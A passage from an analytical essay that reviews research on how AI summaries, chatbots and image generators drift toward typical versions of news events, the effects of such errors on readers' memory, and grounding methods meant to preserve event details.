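The model can also lose the detail before any such conflict arises. A 50-word summary can't hold everything in a 600-word article, so the model may leave the detail out. If the model includes it, the wording may be too broad, such as "building" instead of "disused cinema". If, to use invented numbers, the detail has a 50% chance of being selected, then a 90% chance of surviving rewording and a 77% chance of surviving the conflict with the prior, it reaches the reader about 35% of the time, and most of the loss happens at selection.

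But selection could also favour unusual details. Journalists value surprise and often put the strangest fact in the headline, so a model that has learned from their work may keep such facts and drop routine ones. We therefore can't tell from selection alone whether summaries favour typical or unusual details.

### An invented example

This news item is invented:

> Fire damaged the Regal cinema in Millbrook on Tuesday. The cinema has not shown a film since 1988 and now stores carpets. A firefighter punched a security guard who was trying to go back inside, police said. Four of the eleven shops on the street closed for the day.

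So is this summary of it:

> A fire has damaged the Regal cinema in Millbrook. A security guard punched a firefighter, police said. Shops on the street closed.

| Article | Summary | Type of change | Toward the usual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cinema closed in 1988 and stores carpets | Not mentioned | Omission | Probably, because readers will imagine a working cinema |
| A firefighter punched a guard | A guard punched a firefighter | Substitution | Yes, if people find attacks on firefighters more typical |
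| Four of the eleven shops closed | Shops on the street closed | Overgeneralisation | Unclear |
| The fire was on Tuesday | Not mentioned | Omission | No |

Overgeneralisation means making a broader claim than the source does. Here the summary drops the number of shops, so readers may assume the whole street closed.

### What the measures capture

Two common measures look at facts in opposite directions:

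recall = checklist facts that the summary keeps / all facts on the checklist

support = summary claims that the source supports / all claims in the summary

A checklist for the Regal might contain the fire, the carpets, the firefighter's punch, the guard's attempt to go back inside and the number of shops that closed. The summary includes only the fire, so its recall is 20%. Of its three claims, one is clearly right, one is false and one is true but vague. Its support is 67% if the vague claim counts as supported and 33% if it doesn't.

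A summary containing only the first sentence would score 100% for support, but its readers would still picture a working cinema. A measure of support therefore can't detect drift that comes from omission. Recall can detect that facts are missing, but not whether summaries omit unusual facts more often than usual ones. To test that, researchers would have to rate the facts for typicality in advance and compare recall of the usual and unusual ones, allowing for each fact's importance and position in the article. The studies of summaries described below don't make this comparison.

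*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) counts the events that a model's summary shares with the article and with a human-written summary. The models' summaries often focused on different events from the human-written ones. The paper concludes that models struggle to identify the main story, although two editors might also disagree about it. The measure doesn't show whether the events the models chose were more routine.

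Overall quality ratings may not reveal the problem either, because a summary can read well with an important detail missing. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) cites large studies in which people judged language models' news summaries comparable to human-written ones.

### Framing, tone and emphasis

A third kind of measure concerns framing, the choice of wording and emphasis that leads readers toward a particular interpretation. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. One article was about a study of meat sold in South Africa. The human-written summary reported that burgers and sausages there had contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. One system instead described a "growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". This looks like drift, because the system replaced the strange details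 with a familiar kind of news story.

To label so many summaries, Pastorino and Moosavi had three OpenAI models vote on whether each one was framed. Experts also labelled 320 of them. They agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the models had labelled "not framed". The researchers used these two figures as weights to estimate each system's framing rate. If the models labelled half of a system's summaries as framed, the estimate would be 0.5 × 77.8% + 0.5 × 16.3% ≈ 47%.

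An estimated 53% of human-written summaries of political news had a frame, compared with 31% for health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded these rates. Models fine-tuned on the same collection of BBC summaries had lower rates than their base versions, so the tendency to add a frame depends on training. The labels record only whether a summary has a frame, not which frame it has or whether the article had the same one, so the study didn't test for a shift toward familiar stories.

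*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) defines framing more narrowly, comparing the sentiment of each source (positive, negative or neutral) with that of its summary. The sentiment changed in 26.4% of cases on average. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the direction of the changes for four models and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. The table combines its figures into three groups, as shares of all summaries.

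| Model | Neutral source, positive or negative summary | Positive or negative source, neutral summary | Positive and negative reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.5% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.9% | 15.5% | 0.8% |

Changes toward and away from neutral were both common. Comparing them fairly would require rates, which depend on how many interviews were neutral to begin with. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and its mistakes could produce apparent changes in either direction. No one established which tone is typical of such interviews, so the changes in tone do not demonstrate drift toward the prototypical.

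The researchers also tested whether summaries overemphasized the beginning of the source. They divided each source into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the beginning than for the middle. In the published study, an average of 10.1% of summaries were biased. In the earlier version, 4.0% to 6.1% of news interview summaries were biased, depending on the model.

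A model that neglects later text will lose usual and unusual details alike, so whether its summary makes an event seem more typical depends on where the unusual details are. A report of a fire may well leave the building's history until the end, and the summary would then omit the fact that the Regal stores carpets. But favouring the beginning of a news article is often reasonable, because reporters tend to put the most important facts first.

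The published study also tested whether the changes affect people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 84% of participants who read a model's summaries of product reviews said they would buy the products, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, though the university calls it "32% more likely". The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in framing, so typical summaries would probably have a smaller effect. Most of the six models in the study were small, and the only closed one was the old GPT-3.5-turbo.

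### When the article contradicts the model's expectations

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested more directly how models respond when a source conflicts with their prior. They used GPT-4o to generate 1,294 questions from web pages on six subjects, including news, drug doses and Olympic records. Each of six models first answered without a document, which revealed its prior, and then answered again with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. For news, they multiplied the correct number by factors from 0.1 to 10. For names, the changes ranged from a similar real name to an absurd one.

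The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. For example, GPT-4o first gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a certain drug. It changed its answer when the document said 30 mg, the correct figure, or 45 mg, but not when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their first answer. This effect varied by subject and was relatively weak for news.

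The table covers the cases in which only the document or only the model's first answer was correct.

| Model | Correct document: model uses it | Correct document: model keeps its own wrong answer | Correct document: model gives a different wrong answer | Wrong document: model adopts its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 4% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Opus | 90% | 4% | 6% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 5% | 7% | 40% |
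| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 7% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 4% | 17% | 53% |

Models rarely held on to a wrong belief when they had a correct document. Five of the six models more often made errors that matched neither the document nor their prior belief. The models did even better on news questions, answering 91–97% correctly with the correct document, compared with 6–11% without one.

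When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to the correct one, Claude Opus's accuracy on news fell from 97% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 97% to 92%. Across all subjects, most of Claude Opus's additional errors matched neither the correct document nor the model's prior, so the prior can't explain most of the decline.

This is evidence of drift toward what a model rates as likely, which isn't always what people consider typical. Resisting extreme values is useful when the document is wrong, as the altered ones always were, but a true and extraordinary figure can also look like an error. *ClashEval* tested questions about single facts, and a model that answers such a question correctly may still leave the fact out of a summary.

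The models in *ClashEval* are more than two years old, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. Some of the evidence about newer chatbots comes from surprising real events.

### Chatbots that deny real events

On the morning in January 2026 when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reporters from WIRED magazine asked the free versions of several chatbots why it had happened. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* called the responses mixed and gave credit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

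The denial replaced an extraordinary event with the normal state of affairs, so this error does run toward the usual. Its cause is less clear. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) notes that chatbots can in theory answer questions about breaking news, but companies may not have optimised them for it. The answer alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT relied on its prior because it didn't search, or searched, found reports of the capture and still followed its prior.

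One striking failure also can't show how often chatbots deny surprising events, or whether they handle ordinary ones better. The earlier version of Alessa and colleagues' study is more systematic, but it tested only small models. The researchers collected about 2,800 political news items from after the models' training and wrote a negated version of each. They asked the models whether each version was true, without supplying articles. A pair counted as correct only if the model accepted the true version and rejected the false one. They did the same with 2,700 older items from 2016 to 2020.

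| Model | Period | True items accepted | False items rejected | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before the cutoff | 74% | 46% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | After the cutoff | 75% | 42% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before the cutoff | 48% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | After the cutoff | 35% | 72% | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | Before the cutoff | 14% | 97% | 12% |
| Phi-3-mini | After the cutoff | 9% | 98% | 8% |

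Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so even on older news these models did little better than chance, or did worse. Their accuracy was only 4 or 5 percentage points lower on events after the cutoff. The published study reports that its models made errors on an average of 60.3% of questions about events after the cutoff. If those models behaved similarly, most of their errors had little to do with how recent the events were.

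Phi-3-mini rejected nearly everything, including 91% of the true recent items, while Llama-3-8B accepted most true items and most false ones. Either pattern could arise without any judgment about what is typical. A test of drift would have to separate surprising events from routine ones, which the study didn't do.

Newer chatbots sometimes treat events that never happened as real. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had written about it. Sensational fakes are often less typical than the truth, so a simple bias toward typical events would have led the models to reject them.

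### Broader conclusions in science summaries

The most informative study of direction concerns science, not news events. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- described whole categories without a number or a word such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective";
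- reported a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied;
- recommended an action.

They called other conclusions restricted. In one example, the original reported that two specified weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses and the length of the trial.

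Peters and Chin-Yee also counted changes in the opposite direction. Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 had restricted conclusions and 20 had generalised ones. Dividing their counts by these totals gives the rates for newer models when the prompt simply asked for a summary:

| Model | Restricted conclusions broadened (of 80) | Generalised conclusions narrowed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
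| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

The rates show a heavy bias toward broad claims in Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed conclusions about equally often, although the raw counts make it look heavily biased too. The rates for narrowing are imprecise because only 20 abstracts had conclusions that could be narrowed.

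However, the models' broader conclusions were less typical of the category, since most of these medical abstracts had restricted ones. Generalised conclusions may be more typical of popular science writing, but the study didn't measure that. A similar change to a news report would turn a statement about four shops into one about the street's shops in general. This would remove detail specific to the event without necessarily making the event seem more typical.

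Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them generalise more often. With this instruction, 80% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the medical abstracts contained generalised conclusions, compared with 65% without it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the instruction reduced the share from 31% to 24%. A temperature of 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. That would make sense if the source had already made the restricted wording the most probable, since a low temperature makes a model more likely to choose the most probable wording.

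Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate than these experts, so they might have done worse.

### News assistants and search summaries

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sources. According to an EBU press release (2025), 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini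 did especially poorly, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the release attributes largely to its sourcing.

Some of the accuracy problems might be drift toward the typical, since they included outdated information, but missing or incorrect sources are not. An assistant that names a former minister instead of the new one misses a recent change, much as an image generator might draw last season's football kit. But the 20% also includes invented details, and the headline figures don't show how many errors moved toward the typical. The study shows that assistants often misreport news. The full EBU report found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, although the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

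Chatbots did better in an August 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when asked about them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test measured resistance to falsehoods, so it doesn't show whether the systems preserve unusual details of true stories.

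*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest of these studies of search summaries. AI Overviews are the generated answers that Google places above some search results. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

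| Label | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Information that contradicted the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. A claim labeled "omitted" appears in the overview but not in the sources. The study measured whether the sources supported the overview's claims, not how much of the sources the overview kept, so an overview that dropped every unusual detail could still get a perfect score.

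Some of the unsupported claims may have had support that the researchers couldn't check, because they didn't collect the text of social media and video pages. If every unsupported claim in an overview that cited such a page was correct, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Pages with weather forecasts and school closures had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the errors made events more typical, but some of their examples suggest it. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described a flight around the Moon that doesn't enter orbit. Another gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony. One cited page mentioned that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length, so the overview had filled in the 2026 end time from what normally happens. Xu and colleagues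 labelled this claim "vague", which counts as supported, so a high support score can include some drift.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical overviews, cites an audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. Such warnings often concern exceptions, such as babies born early. Without them, advice that suits a typical baby may be wrong for the one in the reader's care.

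## How AI depictions affect newsrooms and readers

AI-generated pictures of real events reach the public through picture libraries, social media, editing software and publishers that generate their own. In November 2023, the Australian news site Crikey reported that Adobe Stock, which sells images to publishers and designers, was offering AI-generated scenes of the Israel–Hamas war. Adobe Stock labelled them as generated, but some small websites had published one of them without telling readers it was AI-generated. Adobe later barred contributors from using titles that imply a generated picture shows a real news event.

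Stock libraries may encourage typical pictures, whether or not people use AI to make them. A contributor can sell a picture more often if it suits many articles, so a picture of a ruined street that could be almost anywhere is probably worth more than one of a street that readers would recognise.

The Facebook pages that AAP FactCheck examined showed places and crowds, but other fakes on social media show individuals. In August 2026, a car travelling the wrong way on the A66 near Middlesbrough, in northern England, hit a police vehicle and killed two officers. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) describes tributes with AI-generated portraits of the two men. The faces didn't match the photographs Cleveland Police released, and the graphic contained an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools.

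A name, an age and a job give almost no information about a face, so a generator given only these has to invent one. The prompt for these portraits is unknown, and nobody has tested whether they look like typical police officers. The portraits are false either way, and relatives of the dead men could have come across tributes that showed strangers.

### Sharpening blurred photographs

Software that sharpens a blurred photograph also has to invent details. If y is the blurred picture and x is a possible sharp version, Bayes' rule gives

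p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The first factor is high for every face that would look like y when blurred. The second is the prior, which is higher for the kinds of face the software has learned to treat as likely. Enlarging a face from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024 replaces each original pixel with 4,096 new ones. Many faces fit the original equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

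PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University released in 2020, turns pixelated photographs of faces into sharp ones. It searches the output of a face generator for a sharp face that matches the pixelated one when shrunk. When people gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man. This face matched the pixelated photograph when shrunk, so comparing the two wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

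Similar errors can mislead people during a manhunt. In September 2025, the FBI published blurred photographs of a man it wanted to identify after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk. Social media users replied with AI-sharpened versions. According to The Verge, one version showed a different shirt, so anyone who relied on it to find the man would have looked for the wrong clothes.

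Some phones alter a picture before the photographer sees it. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) notes that a phone may combine several shots or remove unwanted elements automatically. In one hypothetical example from the paper, a filter removes bystanders from a picture that later becomes evidence of a crime. A newsroom that receives such a picture from a witness may have no reason to suspect it, because the witness took it in good faith.

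### Newsroom rules and stock photographs

In guidance published in August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) told its journalists not to use generative AI to add or remove anything in photographs, video or audio, and to treat the output of such tools as unvetted source material. AP also ruled out distributing AI-generated pictures that it suspected of depicting reality falsely, unless the picture was the subject of a story and the caption made its origin clear. Under these rules, AP could show the Austral video in an article about fakes but not in a report on the fire.

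WIRED's 2023 policy allowed some AI-generated images but barred using them in place of stock photographs, because many photographers rely on income from stock libraries.

Newsrooms have a reasonable case, on accuracy alone, for using generated images instead of stock photographs that don't show the event in the story, such as the anonymous shopper above an article on inflation. Using a generated person also keeps a real person from appearing beside a story about debt or illness that has nothing to do with them.

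The case is weaker when an article concerns a particular event. A stock photograph of another theatre fire would also give readers the wrong idea of the Austral, so banning generated pictures wouldn't by itself prevent the problem. But an editor can usually find out where a photograph came from and state in the caption that it shows a different fire. A generated picture doesn't show another real fire that the caption could identify, and readers may think it shows the fire at the Austral. An obvious drawing would be less likely to mislead them.

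### What audiences accept

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with different uses of AI in news.

| Who produces the news | Share comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely AI | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly a journalist, with help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely a journalist | 62% |

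Only 26% of respondents were comfortable with newsrooms using AI to create a realistic image when no photograph was available, compared with 55% who were comfortable with its use to correct spelling and grammar. This suggests that many people would object to a generated picture of the Collingwood fire even if the newsroom had tried to make it accurate. The result is weaker evidence of how they would react to an illustration for an article on inflation, because the question was about replacing a missing photograph.

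*Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports that watching AI-generated videos disrupted people's confidence in authentic ones. Its 100 participants first watched either AI-generated or human-made videos, and then both groups watched human-made ones. The study covered short social media videos in general, but if the same thing happens with news, people might doubt accurate footage of a strange event.

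### Summaries that omitted a collision

In the studies so far, people gave opinions about AI content. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether an error in an AI summary changes what people remember of something they have seen. It first examined the errors models make when they are not prompted to mislead.

One experiment used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian gets up, the driver gets out and the two meet. The clips are identical except that one shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and older Google model, each summarised each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for at least 300 words of neutral, factual description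 without speculation.

The researchers listed 19 central details in advance. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of them, and each summary contained seven to 21 errors.

| Error | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Does not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 95% |
| Gets at least one less important detail wrong | 90% |
| Gets at least one central detail wrong | 65% |
| Adds something that was not in the clip | 60% |

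The additions included pedestrians, vehicles and erratic driving. These percentages come from only two clips, two models and one prompt, so they don't give a general error rate for AI video summaries, but the results are still poor for such a simple scene.

Leaving out the collision makes the clip sound less like a typical road accident, which normally involves one. A model that classified the scene as an accident and drifted toward the typical version should have mentioned a collision, and might have added one if it had detected none. The omission could still be mistaken for drift toward the typical, because it makes the clip sound like ordinary traffic.

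Poor perception is a simpler explanation. Models that accept video often work from a sample of still frames. If a program takes one frame per second and an impact lasts 0.3 seconds, the impact will fall between frames 70% of the time. The pedestrian's fall and recovery should last longer, so sampling alone may not account for the omission. But one summary stated that the pedestrian had moved slightly without entering the road, which suggests the model misread the scene. A model unsure about the impact might also have left it out because the prompt forbade speculation.

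Models make many errors with other videos too. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) assessed summaries of 120 clips and found that 64.2% included every legally relevant event and 55% were free of factual errors. These figures measure general accuracy, so they don't show whether the errors made the events look more typical.

Researchers could test whether the model failed to detect the collision or just left it out of its summary by asking it directly whether the car hit anyone. They would also need to ask this about a clip without a collision, in case the model always answered yes. If it answered correctly both times but omitted the collision from its summary, the problem would be in how it chose what to report.

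### A false detail in a summary

Sim and colleagues recruited US adults for the memory experiment through the online platform Prolific. Medical Insider (2026), a Russian medical news site, reports that 360 people began the study, 331 completed it, and the main analysis covered 328.

Each participant watched one of the clips. After 24 to 48 hours, they read a summary that named either the correct sign or the other one, then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original clip. ChatGPT wrote the summaries, but the researchers chose one of the better ones and edited it to control the error.

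Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high in the accurate group. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

The accurate summary may have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten, so the whole gap doesn't measure damage. A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose that a share s of people answer according to the summary, while the rest rely on memory and are right with probability m:

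accurate summary: s + (1 − s) · m = 83.6%

misleading summary: (1 − s) · m = 44.8%

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s ≈ 39%, and therefore m ≈ 73%. If the people who followed the summary would otherwise have remembered as well as the rest, 73% of participants would have been right without a summary. On these assumptions, the misleading summary lowered accuracy by 28 points and the accurate one raised it by 10. Testing a group that read no summary would give a better estimate.

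Participants answered an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6% knew that the scene took place in daytime, which the summary didn't mention. The false sign in the summary therefore affected answers about the sign without making people forget the rest of the clip. Some participants may have trusted the text over a weak memory of the sign, and others may have come to remember the wrong one, but the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

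The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of the AI group and 43.4% of the transcriber group answered correctly, which is not a significant difference. Trust in AI and frequency of chatbot use also had no significant effect.

People adopted a false detail about a road sign, whereas the most serious error in the models' own summaries was leaving out that a car hit a pedestrian. A road sign is easy to overlook, but someone who watched the collision may well remember it even if the summary omits it. Sim and colleagues didn't test how that omission affects memory. The false sign also wasn't an example of drift, because they changed the sign in both directions. Comparing the two directions could show whether people adopt a typical error more readily, if other people had first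 rated which sign was more typical.

### Edited pictures and police reports

Pictures can have a similar effect. In a study published at the 2025 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Pataranutaporn and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups. Everyone looked through 24 pictures for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for another two. They then saw a second set of pictures or videos and answered questions about the originals.

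For two of the groups, the researchers used Adobe's AI tools to alter 12 of the pictures, such as by adding a military vehicle to one and removing signs of melting ice from another. For two of the groups, a video generator turned the pictures into five-second clips. The table shows the average answers to the 12 questions about these pictures, with wrong answers counted as false memories. People could also answer that they were unsure.

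| Second set | False memories (of 12) | Correct answers (of 12) | Confidence in false memories (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Videos of the original pictures | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited pictures | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited pictures | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

People who saw only the originals also made mistakes. Compared with them, people who saw the edited pictures had about 1.5 more false memories, and people who saw videos of the edited pictures had about 2.4 more. The groups performed similarly on the 12 pictures that the researchers hadn't edited, so it is unlikely that one group just had worse memories.

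Changes to people caused the most false memories, which rose from 19% with the originals to 45% with videos of edited pictures. False memories rose from 16% to 37% for objects and from 10% to 33% for surroundings. The paper reports this last increase as 2.2 times, but its averages imply 3.5.

The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image", and false memories still increased. But every group saw this label, including the one that saw only originals, so the experiment can't show whether labels reduce the effect. The researchers chose the edits themselves, and some removed unusual details while others added them, so the results concern false details in general.

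Text and conversation can also mislead people about something they have read. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article and found that a chatbot could increase false memories by inserting false information into a discussion of it.

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested the harm from such misinformation and two ways to limit it. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired readers' memory and changed how they viewed the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

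One safeguard was to have participants look for errors in the report, and the other was to show them footage from an officer's body camera. The paper calls the safeguards "largely effective", while the same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Both descriptions could be right if the safeguards removed most of the effect. Newspaper readers can look for errors too, but they rarely have footage of the event, and they may miss a plausible error if they know nothing else about what happened.

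### When AI summaries help people learn

AI summaries can also improve memory. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's summaries of historical events with human-written texts. In the first of two experiments, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in an AI summary or in a text adapted from a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read about that strike and about student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia articles lightly edited to match the AI summaries in length.

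In both experiments, people who read the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than people who read the human text, by 0.48 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of an AI summary would have done better than about 68% of those who read the human text. The advantage remained when the researchers told people that AI had written the summary, and when they prompted GPT-4o to write from a conservative or liberal viewpoint.

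Karell and colleagues suggest that AI summaries are easier to read partly because developers train models to produce text that people like. The summaries had shorter sentences and better readability scores than the Wikipedia articles. The same preference for easy reading may encourage familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but familiar wording can still convey an unusual fact.

The experiments largely excluded the omissions that cause drift. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o the test questions and answers and told it to include that information. In the second, they used only questions that readers could answer from every version of the text. Participants took the test immediately after reading, so the results don't show how long the advantage lasts.

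The findings are therefore compatible with those of Sim and colleagues. Whether a reader learns a fact depends on two things:

P(reader learns the fact) = P(text includes it) × P(reader recalls it | text includes it)

Karell and colleagues measured how well readers recall the facts they read, and kept the chance that a summary includes a given fact close to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers recall 50% of the facts in an article and 65% of the facts in an AI summary. If the article always includes a detail, readers of the summary are more likely to recall it only if the summary includes it more than 77% of the time. A clear summary could teach people more about the main events of a theatre fire while leaving fewer of them aware that the theatre was derelict.

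### From individual memories to public memory

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that edited pictures could gradually change how the public remembers protests. A broader conjecture is that typical AI images will replace the public memory of particular events. The experiments show that people can adopt a plausible false detail, which supports one step in this argument. But they tested memory soon after people saw the false material, and a public memory would have to last for months or years.

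The effect would also depend on how many people saw the false version. If a fifth of Melbourne's residents had seen the Austral video, and 39% of them had adopted its version of the building, about 8% of the city would remember a grand theatre because of it. The 39% comes from the simple model of the road-sign experiment and may be far too high or too low for a building. News photographs could also correct some of the errors.

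Errors in AI pictures are more likely to mislead the public as a whole if they run in the same direction. If some pictures exaggerate a crowd and others shrink it, many people will misjudge its size, but their average estimate may be roughly accurate. The errors won't cancel out if nearly all the pictures exaggerate it. The evidence on guidance, preference training and defaults gives reasons to expect errors in a common direction, but nobody has traced such errors from a set of news pictures to what people remember.

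Most people who see a news picture never saw the event. In the memory experiments, participants were first given an accurate video, picture or text, which they could compare with the false version. Someone whose only source is a generated picture has no earlier memory to compare it with, so they might accept a false detail more easily. But people may pay little attention to a picture in a social media feed and soon forget it.

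A study of the Austral fire could ask people months later to describe the building, then compare those who had seen the video with those who had seen only photographs. People who follow clickbait pages may differ from other readers in many ways, so a better test would randomly assign people to see real or generated pictures of an event they didn't know about, then interview them again several months later.

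## What keeps event details intact

How to preserve a detail depends on how it would be lost. If a prompt doesn't mention that a theatre was derelict, someone has to add that fact. If the prompt does mention it and the generator still draws a grand theatre, changing the sampling may help more than adding information. A model summarising an article already has the fact in its source, so the task is to include it in the summary without changing its meaning.

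### Finding the missing facts

Grounding adds source material to the prompt, so fewer events fit it. A report that the Austral was dilapidated almost rules out fires in well-kept theatres, and a recent photograph of the theatre does the same for fires in buildings with a different front.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, describe a system called ORIG that grounds a picture in five steps:

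1. A quick search gives a language model basic information about the names in the prompt.
2. The model lists the facts that are still missing. It writes text searches for facts such as who was involved, and image searches for how things look.
3. It discards results that don't fit the prompt or that conflict with other evidence, and searches again if it still lacks important facts.
4. It picks out the details that a picture can show and adds them to the prompt.
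5. An image generator receives the longer prompt along with the chosen reference pictures.

For the Collingwood fire, the third step would have to exclude photographs from the years when the Austral was still a cinema, because the building's condition had changed by the time of the fire.

To test the system, Tian and colleagues wrote prompts that require outside knowledge and discarded those that models could already illustrate correctly. For each remaining prompt, people collected references and wrote true-or-false questions about what the picture should show. GPT-5 answered these questions for each generated picture. The table gives the share of correct details for the 49 prompts about events when GPT-5 also did the searching.

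| Information supplied | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 17.7% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Prompt expanded from GPT-5's own knowledge | 31.9% | 38.1% | 39.5% |
| Retrieved pictures | 34.4% | 41.9% | 40.6% |
| Retrieved text | 34.9% | 48.1% | 45.4% |
| Retrieved text and pictures | 36.7% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| References chosen by people | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.1% |

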